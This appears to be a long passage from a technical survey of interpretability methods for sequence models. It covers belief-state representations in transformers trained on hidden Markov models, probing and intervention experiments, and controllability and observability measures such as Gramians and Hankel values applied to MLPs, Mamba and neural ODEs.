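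| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | Separation | Alignment | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Requests for flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the network usually misclassified them. Questions about aircraft did not form a distinct cluster, yet the network classified most of them correctly. Visible clusters are an unreliable guide here, as they were for extracted automata. The rare intents have very few test examples, so these results are rough.

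### What interventions have tested

The evidence for the intent regions is weaker than the evidence for the modifier directions. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not alter the state or compare the clusters with those of untrained networks, an important control given Kolen's results. Their explanation is simple to test, however. If poor alignment causes the errors on flight numbers, turning the readout weights toward that cluster should correct many of them.

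Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test the sentiment total by moving the state along the line. Such a move would change the output immediately as a matter of arithmetic, because the readout is linear and roughly parallel to the line. Only the later effects would be informative. A shift equal to the effect of five positive words should persist through neutral text, and about five equally strong negative words should cancel it.

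Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system keeps a running total. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. They then estimated how much each position in the series affected the answer. A running total would weight all positions equally, but when the models answered directly, the last few letters affected the answer far more than the rest. When the models reasoned in text first, the weights became nearly equal. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote out new counts, so equal weights did not require a total stored during reading.

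## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities, and the state determines the odds of each visible symbol. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities together form the belief state. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly what an ideal observer of these sequences would keep track of, which nobody can do for a perfect reader of film reviews.

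### Updating a belief

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. State A emits the symbol 0 with probability 0.9, and state B emits it with probability 0.2. Otherwise they emit 1. After each symbol, the process switches state with probability 0.1.

An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a 0 uses Bayes's rule to update that belief to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The process may then switch states, which lowers the belief to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75. The probability that the next symbol is 0 has risen from 0.55 to 0.73. The belief depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts, since the sequence 01 leaves a belief of 0.32 in A and 10 leaves 0.51.

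In general, if η is the row vector of beliefs and the observer sees the symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x. In the example, T⁽⁰⁾ has rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18), and one multiplication accounts for both the symbol and the possible switch of state. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every possible future, so they are predictively equivalent.

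### The Mess3 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol represent such beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

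A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. An observer's belief starts at the centre, and a first A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A moves it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B instead moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each symbol has its own map from the triangle to itself, and applying the three maps in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Kolen used the same mathematics to explain the clusters in untrained recurrent networks, so a fractal alone is not evidence of learning.

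The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols. The researchers ran every possible input through it and recorded the final residual stream, a, at each position. They used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c for which Wa + c came closest to the correct belief. The points Wa + c formed the predicted fractal.

A regression from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce a pattern that the network does not contain, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved. When the researchers fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce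 the fractal from activations with no systematic relation to the beliefs.

### Beyond the next symbol

In Mess3, the probabilities of the three possible next symbols determine the belief, so a network that represented only its next-symbol prediction would also contain the belief. To separate the belief from the prediction, Shai and colleagues used the Random–Random–XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

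Suppose an observer knows that the last symbol was the first random bit of a group. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever that bit was. But the next two symbols will match if the bit was 0 and differ if it was 1, so an ideal observer must distinguish the two histories even though they give the same next-symbol probabilities.

The process has 36 distinct belief states. To see whether the transformer distinguished them, the researchers measured the distances between its representations of them. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-symbol predictions explained only 31 percent.

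They could not recover these beliefs well from any single layer, including the last. The regression succeeded only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. This makes sense for a transformer, because the last layer at a given position only has to contain enough information to predict the next symbol, while later positions can attend to that position's earlier layers. A longer vector also makes a regression easier to fit, but here too the error fell as the network's predictions improved.

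A transformer can solve a task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example that Rick Goldstein built by hand for the Random–Random–XOR task. Finding a linear representation in trained networks is therefore an empirical result about what training produces.

### What training adds

Beliefs often depend mostly on the last few symbols, which even an untrained transformer passes along. X tested how much this matters by fitting belief probes to the trained and untrained transformers described earlier, and to a plain list of the last four tokens. The table shows each probe's error.

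| Clues to the hidden state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Weaker | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Very weak | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe scored almost the same on the trained and untrained networks, and it scored higher on the token list than on either. So a high probe score on such a process is not evidence that a network learned to track beliefs. However, X stopped training each model once its loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible, which may have been too early for the models to learn finer distinctions.

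Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that on Mess3 and two other processes, the regression error was high for randomly initialised networks and low for trained ones. The true beliefs also fitted the trained networks better than the beliefs of an approximate model with a three-symbol memory did. Transformers and LSTMs developed similar geometries.

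No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the other two processes. A single quantum bit, whose state an observer can describe with a few real numbers, is enough to generate one of them, and the other requires a more general kind of state. The networks are ordinary programs that use no quantum physics. Their activations can hold the required numbers because they do not have to be probabilities of a fixed list of states, as the beliefs of a finite hidden Markov model do.

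### How attention limits the update

The belief update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Its attention heads add up contributions from earlier tokens with non-negative weights. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best approximation to the belief update that such a sum can give. This approximation starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one the observer had seen.

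In the two-state example, a single 0 raises the belief in A by about 0.25 at the next step, and each further step multiplies this increase by 0.8. After three 0s in a row, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 1.11, which cannot be a probability. The exact belief is 0.87, so some computation after attention has to reduce the sum.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the one their formula predicted. The feed-forward block then changed it into the shape of the belief fractal. Under the formula, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the attention weights decayed at about this rate.

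When x is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at every step. One attention head cannot do this because its attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

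These results are stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because the theory predicts the attention weights and the number of heads, neither of which was fitted to the belief states. The predictions matched less well when the symbols were much more or much less informative, and the researchers have no comparable formula for the feed-forward block.

### Several hidden processes at once

The number of dimensions a belief needs can grow exponentially with the number of processes it covers. N processes running side by side, each with three hidden states, have 3ᴺ joint states, so a belief over these states needs 3ᴺ − 1 numbers. If the processes are independent, an observer can keep a separate belief about each one, which takes only 2N numbers.

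In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They combined five processes, each with a belief that varies in two dimensions, and gave every combination of the five outputs its own token, so the 432 tokens did not themselves reveal the five parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total.

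Regression recovered all five beliefs, but it would have done so whether the model represented them jointly or separately, so the researchers counted dimensions instead. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the model's activations. After training, 11 did, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

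The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are random has to track correlations between the five beliefs, so tracking each belief separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, and the transformers recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 20 percent noise, the activations stayed close to representing each belief separately. An analyst who finds separate variables in a network therefore cannot conclude that they are independent in the data.

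### Changing the belief inside the network

Shai and colleagues (2024) decoded beliefs from their transformer but did not test whether it uses them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), using the same trained Mess3 network. They calculated the smallest change in activations that would shift a probe's reading to a chosen belief, made that change, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief.

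The change had almost no effect on the output when the probe was fitted with ordinary regression, but it mostly steered the output as predicted when the probe was fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

| Probe | Decoding error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The cause lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

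w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the belief, σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, n is the number of samples and λ is the ridge penalty. Suppose a direction that the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, and a nearly silent direction has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the silent direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, they become 0.24 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held more than 90 percent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

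Held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe still decoded beliefs on such data about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe. The ridge probe, which relies on directions that affect behaviour, gives a visibly distorted picture of the triangle, so the clean fractal comes from directions that have little effect on behaviour.

Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the readout, where a change can affect only the next prediction. In Mess3, that prediction determines the belief, so their experiment cannot show that the network carries the belief forward and updates it.

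Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested networks of about 4,000 parameters on a simpler belief. Each group of three tokens contained a cause and two effects in random order, and each effect matched the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, two effects that agree raise the belief in the matching cause to 0.94, and two that disagree leave it at 0.5.

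For one set of tokens, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The networks still predicted it far better than chance, though less accurately than for the other sets, so they probably had not memorised a separate answer for each combination. Attention combined the evidence into a single belief coordinate, and changing this coordinate shifted the predictions for the remaining variables as Bayes's rule requires.

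### Histories that should be equivalent

Regression onto beliefs covers only the directions it fits. Two histories with the same belief could still produce different activations elsewhere in the network, which could change later outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for such effects using only the model's outputs, on tasks whose rules form a finite automaton.

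"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a game to show why next-step accuracy is a poor test of whether a model tracks the underlying state. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can also allow the same next moves, so telling them apart may require a long series of moves.

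Their two tests follow from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the compression test, two histories lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the model should accept a continuation that is valid after only one of them after that history but not the other.

The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. Each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million states. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks. The last column of the table shows how often a model still completed a valid route when the researchers replaced 10 percent of its turns with other legal turns.

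| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe usually recovered the current intersection. But those trained on shortest routes treated equivalent histories differently and failed when they had to leave their planned route. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets in impossible directions. Adding errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

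The compression test fails a pair of histories if the model accepts even one continuation after one history but not the other. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every token in it a probability above 0.01, so a small difference near this threshold can cause a failure. This may be why the random-walk model scored only 0.50 on the test but still completed 97 percent of its routes when detours replaced half the turns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends the approach with a test that does not depend on such a threshold.

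Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games passed both tests but one trained on championship games did poorly. Random walks and synthetic games expose a model to many unusual states that expert play and shortest routes avoid. Mess3 is even easier, because it has three hidden states and its training sequences cover nearly every short history.

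### Language models and unknown processes

A language model that reads a sequence from an unfamiliar process has to infer the process as well as its hidden state. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) treats this as belief updating too. For example, if the sequence comes from flipping a coin of unknown bias, all histories of the same length with the same number of heads lead to the same belief about the bias.

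In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models, without further training, long sequences from hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences got longer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the belief states, including a noisy version of the fractal.

The researchers then copied activations from one sequence into another and found that in later layers, the prediction changed accordingly. In the first three layers, when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe decoded the beliefs well, but even replacing the entire residual vector at one position failed, possibly because later layers can still get information about the original sequence from other positions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were also easy to decode, but no replacement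 worked at any layer.

Dai and colleagues also compared the ideal beliefs with the internal quantities of simpler methods. Across both kinds of process they compared, the quantity with the strongest effect on predictions came from a method that uses only a short window of recent symbols. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer without performing its step-by-step update. The simplest version of the window method adds one contribution per recent symbol, much like the attention sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found. A belief that can be decoded from a model could therefore have been computed in more than one way.

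In all these experiments, the researchers knew the process or rules behind the data, so they knew which variable to look for and what each intervention should do, and the results could prove them wrong. The choice of hidden states was still partly up to them, because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues use the smallest. For ordinary text, researchers have no known set of hidden states to start from.

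In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without such a list. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few learned features. The method then groups related features and checks whether their joint activity fills a shape with three or more corners. The search found 13 candidates.

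Such a shape can also arise when each feature covers its own range of contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether a position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of three groups of randomly chosen features did. Steering was less conclusive, because the random groups scored up to 0.36 and most candidates scored no higher. Only one candidate both passed the prediction test and had a steering score above that, at 0.42. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but it failed the prediction test for positions in the interior of the triangle, where a belief divided between several states should lie.

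## Controllability and observability measures applied to trained networks

Control engineers can rank the directions of a state space without first choosing a variable to look for, whereas searches for belief states usually start from a known variable. They use Gramians, which replace the yes-or-no answer of Kalman's rank test with measures of how strongly inputs drive each direction and how strongly each direction affects the outputs. Since 2025, several researchers have applied such measures to neural networks to find which units matter and which they can remove.

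### Gramians and Hankel singular values

For a stable linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t), the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q are

P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …

Each successive term of P covers inputs from one step earlier, and each successive term of Q covers outputs one step later. In the first section's system of two fading tallies, A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal. If the input feeds both tallies equally, the diagonal entries of P are 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26 and 1 + 0.25 + 0.06 + … ≈ 1.33. The first entry is larger because the first tally fades more slowly and so retains more of the past inputs. If the output is the first tally alone, the diagonal entries of Q are about 5.26 and 0.

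A direction affects the system's behaviour only if inputs reach it and outputs depend on it. The Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, combine these two conditions. They are 5.26 and 0 when the output is the first tally, and 5.98 and 0.62 when the output is the sum of both tallies.

Engineers use these values to simplify systems. In balanced truncation, they choose coordinates in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel values on the diagonal, and then delete the directions with the smallest values. Measured over the whole sequence, the resulting error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values times the size of the input. In the example, deleting the weaker direction gives an error of at most 1.24 times the size of the input. For comparison, a constant input of 1 drives the full system's output to 12.

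Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, used balanced truncation during training to shrink recurrent networks with linear state updates. On an image classification task, networks cut from 384 state dimensions to about 92 scored 85.7 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for full-size networks and 81.8 percent for networks that had about 92 dimensions from the start.

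The number of large Hankel values depends on training as well as on the task, so it does not show how many variables the task requires. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) describes a training method that acts directly on these values and produces networks that keep their accuracy after heavy truncation.

### Moon's linearised network

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied Gramians to feedforward networks, which process an input in a single pass. The state is the list of activations in all the hidden layers. At a chosen input, Moon computes two Jacobians. B describes how each hidden activation responds to a small change in the input, and C describes how the output responds to a small change in each hidden activation. Moon sets A to zero, so only the first term of each Gramian remains:

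W_C = BBᵀ and W_O = CᵀC

The Hankel values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_C W_O, and Moon calls the eigenvectors "modes". A neuron's importance is the sum, over all modes, of the square of its entry in the mode times that mode's Hankel value.

The smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output, with weights that Moon chose for illustration. At x = 0.5, the Jacobians are

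B = (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073)ᵀ

C = (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438)

The diagonal of W_C is (0.548, 0.056, 0.215, 0.005), and the diagonal of W_O is (0, 0, 0.474, 0.192). The product of the two matrices has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 0.0827, so the only nonzero Hankel value is 0.288. The corresponding mode is (0.815, −0.262, 0.511, 0.080), and the four importance scores are 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002. Moon concludes that the first neuron of the first layer dominates the pathway from input to output and that the second neuron of the second layer is almost irrelevant to it.

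### What the Hankel values and modes contain

For any two matrices X and Y whose products are defined in both orders, XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If X is B and Y is BᵀCᵀC, it follows that BBᵀCᵀC has the same nonzero eigenvalues as

BᵀCᵀCB = (CB)ᵀ(CB)

These are the squared singular values of CB, and by the chain rule, CB is the ordinary derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. In the example,

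CB = 0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073 = 0.288

which is Moon's Hankel value. Anyone could measure it from outside the network by changing the input slightly. Two networks that compute the same function have the same Hankel values at every input, however different their hidden layers are.

Moon's second example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and two outputs. Its largest Hankel value is 0.198 at one input point and 0.060 at another, where many neurons are close to saturation. Moon attributes the drop to reduced controllability inside the network, but the Hankel values show only that the output is less sensitive to the input at the second point.

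The modes contain only limited information about the hidden layers. If v is a mode with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, then v = B(BᵀCᵀCv)/λ, so v is a combination of the columns of B. Since B has one column per input, a network with one input has only one possible mode, which is B scaled to length 1. Dividing the B above by its length, 0.908, gives Moon's mode. The four importance scores are therefore proportional to the squares of the neurons' responses to the input. C changes all four scores by the same factor, so the ranking does not depend on how strongly each neuron affects the output.

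W_O also treats the first layer's neurons as unobservable by construction, because they affect the output only through the second layer and their entries in C are therefore zero. Full derivatives of the output, calculated from Moon's weights, are 0.270 for the layer's first neuron and −0.370 for its second. The second neuron therefore affects the output more strongly, although its importance score is about a tenth of the first neuron's.

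Putting the Jacobian from the first layer to the second into A would correct the observability of the first layer. The Hankel values would still add no information, because the two nonzero ones would both be 0.288, the same input-output derivative repeated once for each hidden layer.

### Scores that change with the units

A change of coordinates x = Tz turns P into T⁻¹P(T⁻¹)ᵀ and Q into TᵀQT. Their product becomes T⁻¹PQT, which has the same eigenvalues as PQ. The Hankel values therefore stay the same, but the scores of individual neurons can change.

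Suppose an analyst records the second neuron of the second layer in units ten times smaller. Its entry in B grows to 0.73, its entry in C shrinks to −0.044, and CB is still 0.288. The last column of the table shows the importance scores after this change.

| Neuron | Response to input | Full effect on output | Importance | Importance in new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 0.117 |
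| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | −0.370 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 | 0.113 |

The neuron that Moon described as almost irrelevant now has nearly the highest score. In a ReLU network, such a change can alter the network itself, not just the notation. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten gives a different network with exactly the same outputs, but the ranking of its neurons could change.

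Multiplying each neuron's response to the input by its full effect on the output avoids this problem, because the factors of ten cancel. The products are 0.200 and 0.088 in the first layer and 0.320 and −0.032 in the second. Each pair adds up to the total effect, 0.288, so each product is the amount of that effect that passes through the neuron.

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) used a more informative measure on image classifiers in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*. They computed the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden layer, so early layers did not count as unobservable, and averaged over many images. They used the covariance of each layer's activations in place of BBᵀ. The result contains information about the hidden layers because no single input-output Jacobian determines it.

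One of their networks classified handwritten digits and had four hidden layers with 1,024 units in total. It took 998 dimensions to cover 99.99 percent of the variance in activity, but only 277 to reach the same threshold for the combined measure. They then built a network with these smaller layer widths, and its accuracy was 95.45 percent, compared with 96.60 percent for the original. Because they trained the smaller network from scratch, this result shows that 277 units are nearly enough for the task, but not that the original network relied on those 277 directions.

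### Influence scores for Mamba

Gramians suit systems whose state persists over time, which is true of state-space language models such as Mamba. Each layer of Mamba has many channels, and each channel carries a state with 16 components from token to token. Component i follows

xᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t)xᵢ(t−1) + bᵢ(t)u(t)

and the channel's output is the sum of cᵢ(t)xᵢ(t), apart from a gate and a term that bypasses the state. The model computes aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ from the current token. Once these coefficients are known for a given text, the recurrence is linear, but they change at every step, so the error guarantee for balanced truncation does not apply.

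*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) calculates an "influence score" for each token by adding up the sizes of the derivatives of a layer's present and future outputs with respect to its input at that token. If a layer has a single state variable that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and its input and output weights are always 1, a token's effects are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. An early token in a long text scores nearly 10, while the last token scores 1. The algorithm also takes absolute values before adding up the components, so effects that would cancel in the output still raise the score.

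Mabrok and Zafari ran six experiments on a model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Late layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as early layers. Prompt tokens scored higher than generated tokens, and Mabrok and Zafari take this as a sign that the model identifies the prompt as the main driver of its output. However, generated tokens have fewer later outputs to affect, so they would tend to score lower even if the model processed all tokens the same way.

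Typing errors in the prompt raised the average score by 6.2 percent in the smallest model. In one of the larger models, various wording changes lowered it by 2 to 7 percent. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the rise as confusion and the fall as successful rejection of noise, but the score measures only the strength of an effect, so it supports neither interpretation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether all three models or only one give content words higher scores than function words. None of the experiments tests whether replacing a high-scoring token changes the model's predictions more than replacing a low-scoring one.

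### Removing states from Mamba-2

In *GHOST*, Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) tested their scores by intervention on Mamba-2, which increased the number of state components from 16 to 128. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the state's memory use from about 12 to about 100 megabytes, which is a practical reason to remove components that do little.

GHOST scores each component by its squared activity times its squared readout weight, x²c², averaged over 128 samples of text. Rescaling a component does not change its score, because xc is the component's contribution to the output. Menezes and Kyrillidis removed the lowest-scoring components and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact model's perplexity was 13.17.

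| Basis for choosing components | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and readout (GHOST) | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| Activity only | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2,158 |
| Readout only | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Size of weights | 29.34 | 39.96 | 69.49 |
| Random choice | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |

Choosing which components to remove by activity alone worked nearly as well as using the full GHOST score until removal reached 90 percent. Choosing by weight size was worse than choosing at random, so an analyst cannot tell from large weights which components the model uses. Because the experiment included random removal as a comparison, it is good evidence that the GHOST score measures influence.

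Scores for single components can still mislead when contributions cancel. Suppose one component always contributes a to the output and another always contributes −a. Both have high scores, but removing both changes nothing, while removing only one causes an error of size a. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) solved this problem for the original Mamba by recording the products of all pairs of contributions. The squared error from removing a set of components is the sum of these products over the set. For the two components above, the sum is a² + a² − 2a² = 0.

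With this measure, Bhattacharya found that the components that matter change with the text. The models read prose, code and technical text in windows of 1,024 tokens, and Bhattacharya removed half of the components. At the most affected layer of each model, a selection fixed in advance caused about twice as much error as one made for each window. Most of this difference disappeared when Bhattacharya replaced the part of bᵢ(t) that differs between components with its average. The changes therefore come mainly from how each token writes to the state.

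The effect also appeared in Falcon-Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 4.48 when intact, 4.82 with the fixed selection, 4.96 with a selection based on Hankel values, and 4.44 with a selection for each window. The selection for each window used the same text that the model had to predict, so its result is a limit and not what a usable method would achieve. In smaller models, a selection based on the first half of a window achieved only about a fifth to a quarter of the possible gain on the second half. A fixed list of important components is therefore an average over texts and may describe any particular text poorly.

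The components are also only one possible set of axes for the state. In Mamba-2, all the components within a head (a group of channels) decay at the same rate, so an analyst can rotate the axes without changing the outputs. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) uses this freedom to delete directions that are weakly written or weakly read, even if they don't line up with single components. In the example of the cancelling pair, suitable axes are the sum and the difference of the two components. If the model reads both components with equal weights, the sum is always zero and the output does not depend on the difference, so both directions score zero.

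Activity is also an unreliable guide to the causal role of larger units. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the strong response of Mamba models to boundary tokens such as line breaks. The most active channels carried the causal effect in the original Mamba, but interventions on Mamba-2 did not support treating the most active heads as the responsible circuit.

### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), in which f is a neural network. In *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) trained one to imitate an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The circuit's state is the current and the voltage across the capacitor, and its output is that voltage. Kalman's test shows that the circuit is controllable and observable, so the researchers knew that a correct analysis should find both properties.

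The training data were 1,500 simulated trajectories with added noise. The analysis used five features to describe the state: the current, the voltage, their squares and their product. The eigenvalues of the controllability Gramian ranged from 5.782 to 0.024 for the circuit and from 5.815 to 0.024 for the network. Those of the observability Gramian ranged from 2.659 to 0.002 for the circuit and from 2.703 to 0.002 for the network.

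This close match suggests that the network learned the circuit's dynamics along the tested trajectories. It is weaker evidence about controllability, because every training trajectory had a constant input of 1 volt. Such data contain no information about how the circuit responds when the input voltage changes.

Islam and Bhadani also note that a full-rank Gramian guarantees only local controllability and observability. In a system with several basins, states in different basins can produce the same output, and an input that works within one basin may be unable to move the state to another. Their circuit has a single equilibrium, so it cannot illustrate the problem, but the one-unit memory h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)) can. Near its stable state at −0.96, a small input changes the next state by about 0.083 times the input. A pulse of 1.93 switches the memory to its other stable state, at 0.96,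 although this linear estimate gives a move only to about −0.80, from where the state would return to −0.96.

### Influence and content

A high score can show that a direction affects the output, especially when removing the direction confirms it, but it does not show what the direction represents. In the one-unit memory, the states 0.96 and −0.96 store opposite memories, but they have the same Jacobian because tanh is symmetric, and therefore the same Gramians and Hankel values. The Gramians of the two-tally system depend only on A, B and C, so they would not change if a tally counted legal terms instead of positive words.

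Finding the content requires other methods, such as probes. Bhattacharya trained a linear probe on how much each component contributed to the output, and the probe classified text as prose, code or technical writing with a mean accuracy of 99.7 percent. These kinds of text are easy to tell apart, and the result does not show that the model itself uses the pattern of contributions to distinguish them.

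A state can also influence a model's output when a probe detects nothing in it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that probes trained on Mamba's raw final state predicted only the most common class. This state carries nearly everything that a layer retains from earlier tokens, so the model's later output must depend on it. The state may hold information in a form that those probes could not extract, and neither a Gramian nor a Hankel value would show what that information is.

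## Whether a language model's state can be recovered from its text

Computing Gramians and Hankel values requires access to a network's equations and activations. Most people who use a language model see only its text, so for them Kalman's question is whether the text determines the model's state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues studied this question in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, with each token as a time step.

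### The window as the state

A language model reads a window of C tokens, x₁ to x_C. The network φ turns the window into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a selection rule π uses the scores to pick the next token, u. The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one at the end:

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t), …, x_{C−1}(t+1) = x_C(t), x_C(t+1) = u(t) = π(φ(x(t)))

The state is the window itself.

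The paper's first theorem is that the last t tokens in the window at time t can be recovered from the output, and that the whole window can be recovered once t reaches C, the window's length. This is because the token that the model picks at step 0 enters the window at position C, and each later step moves it one place to the left and puts a newer token behind it. At time t, the last t positions therefore hold the last t generated tokens in order, and at time C these tokens fill the window.

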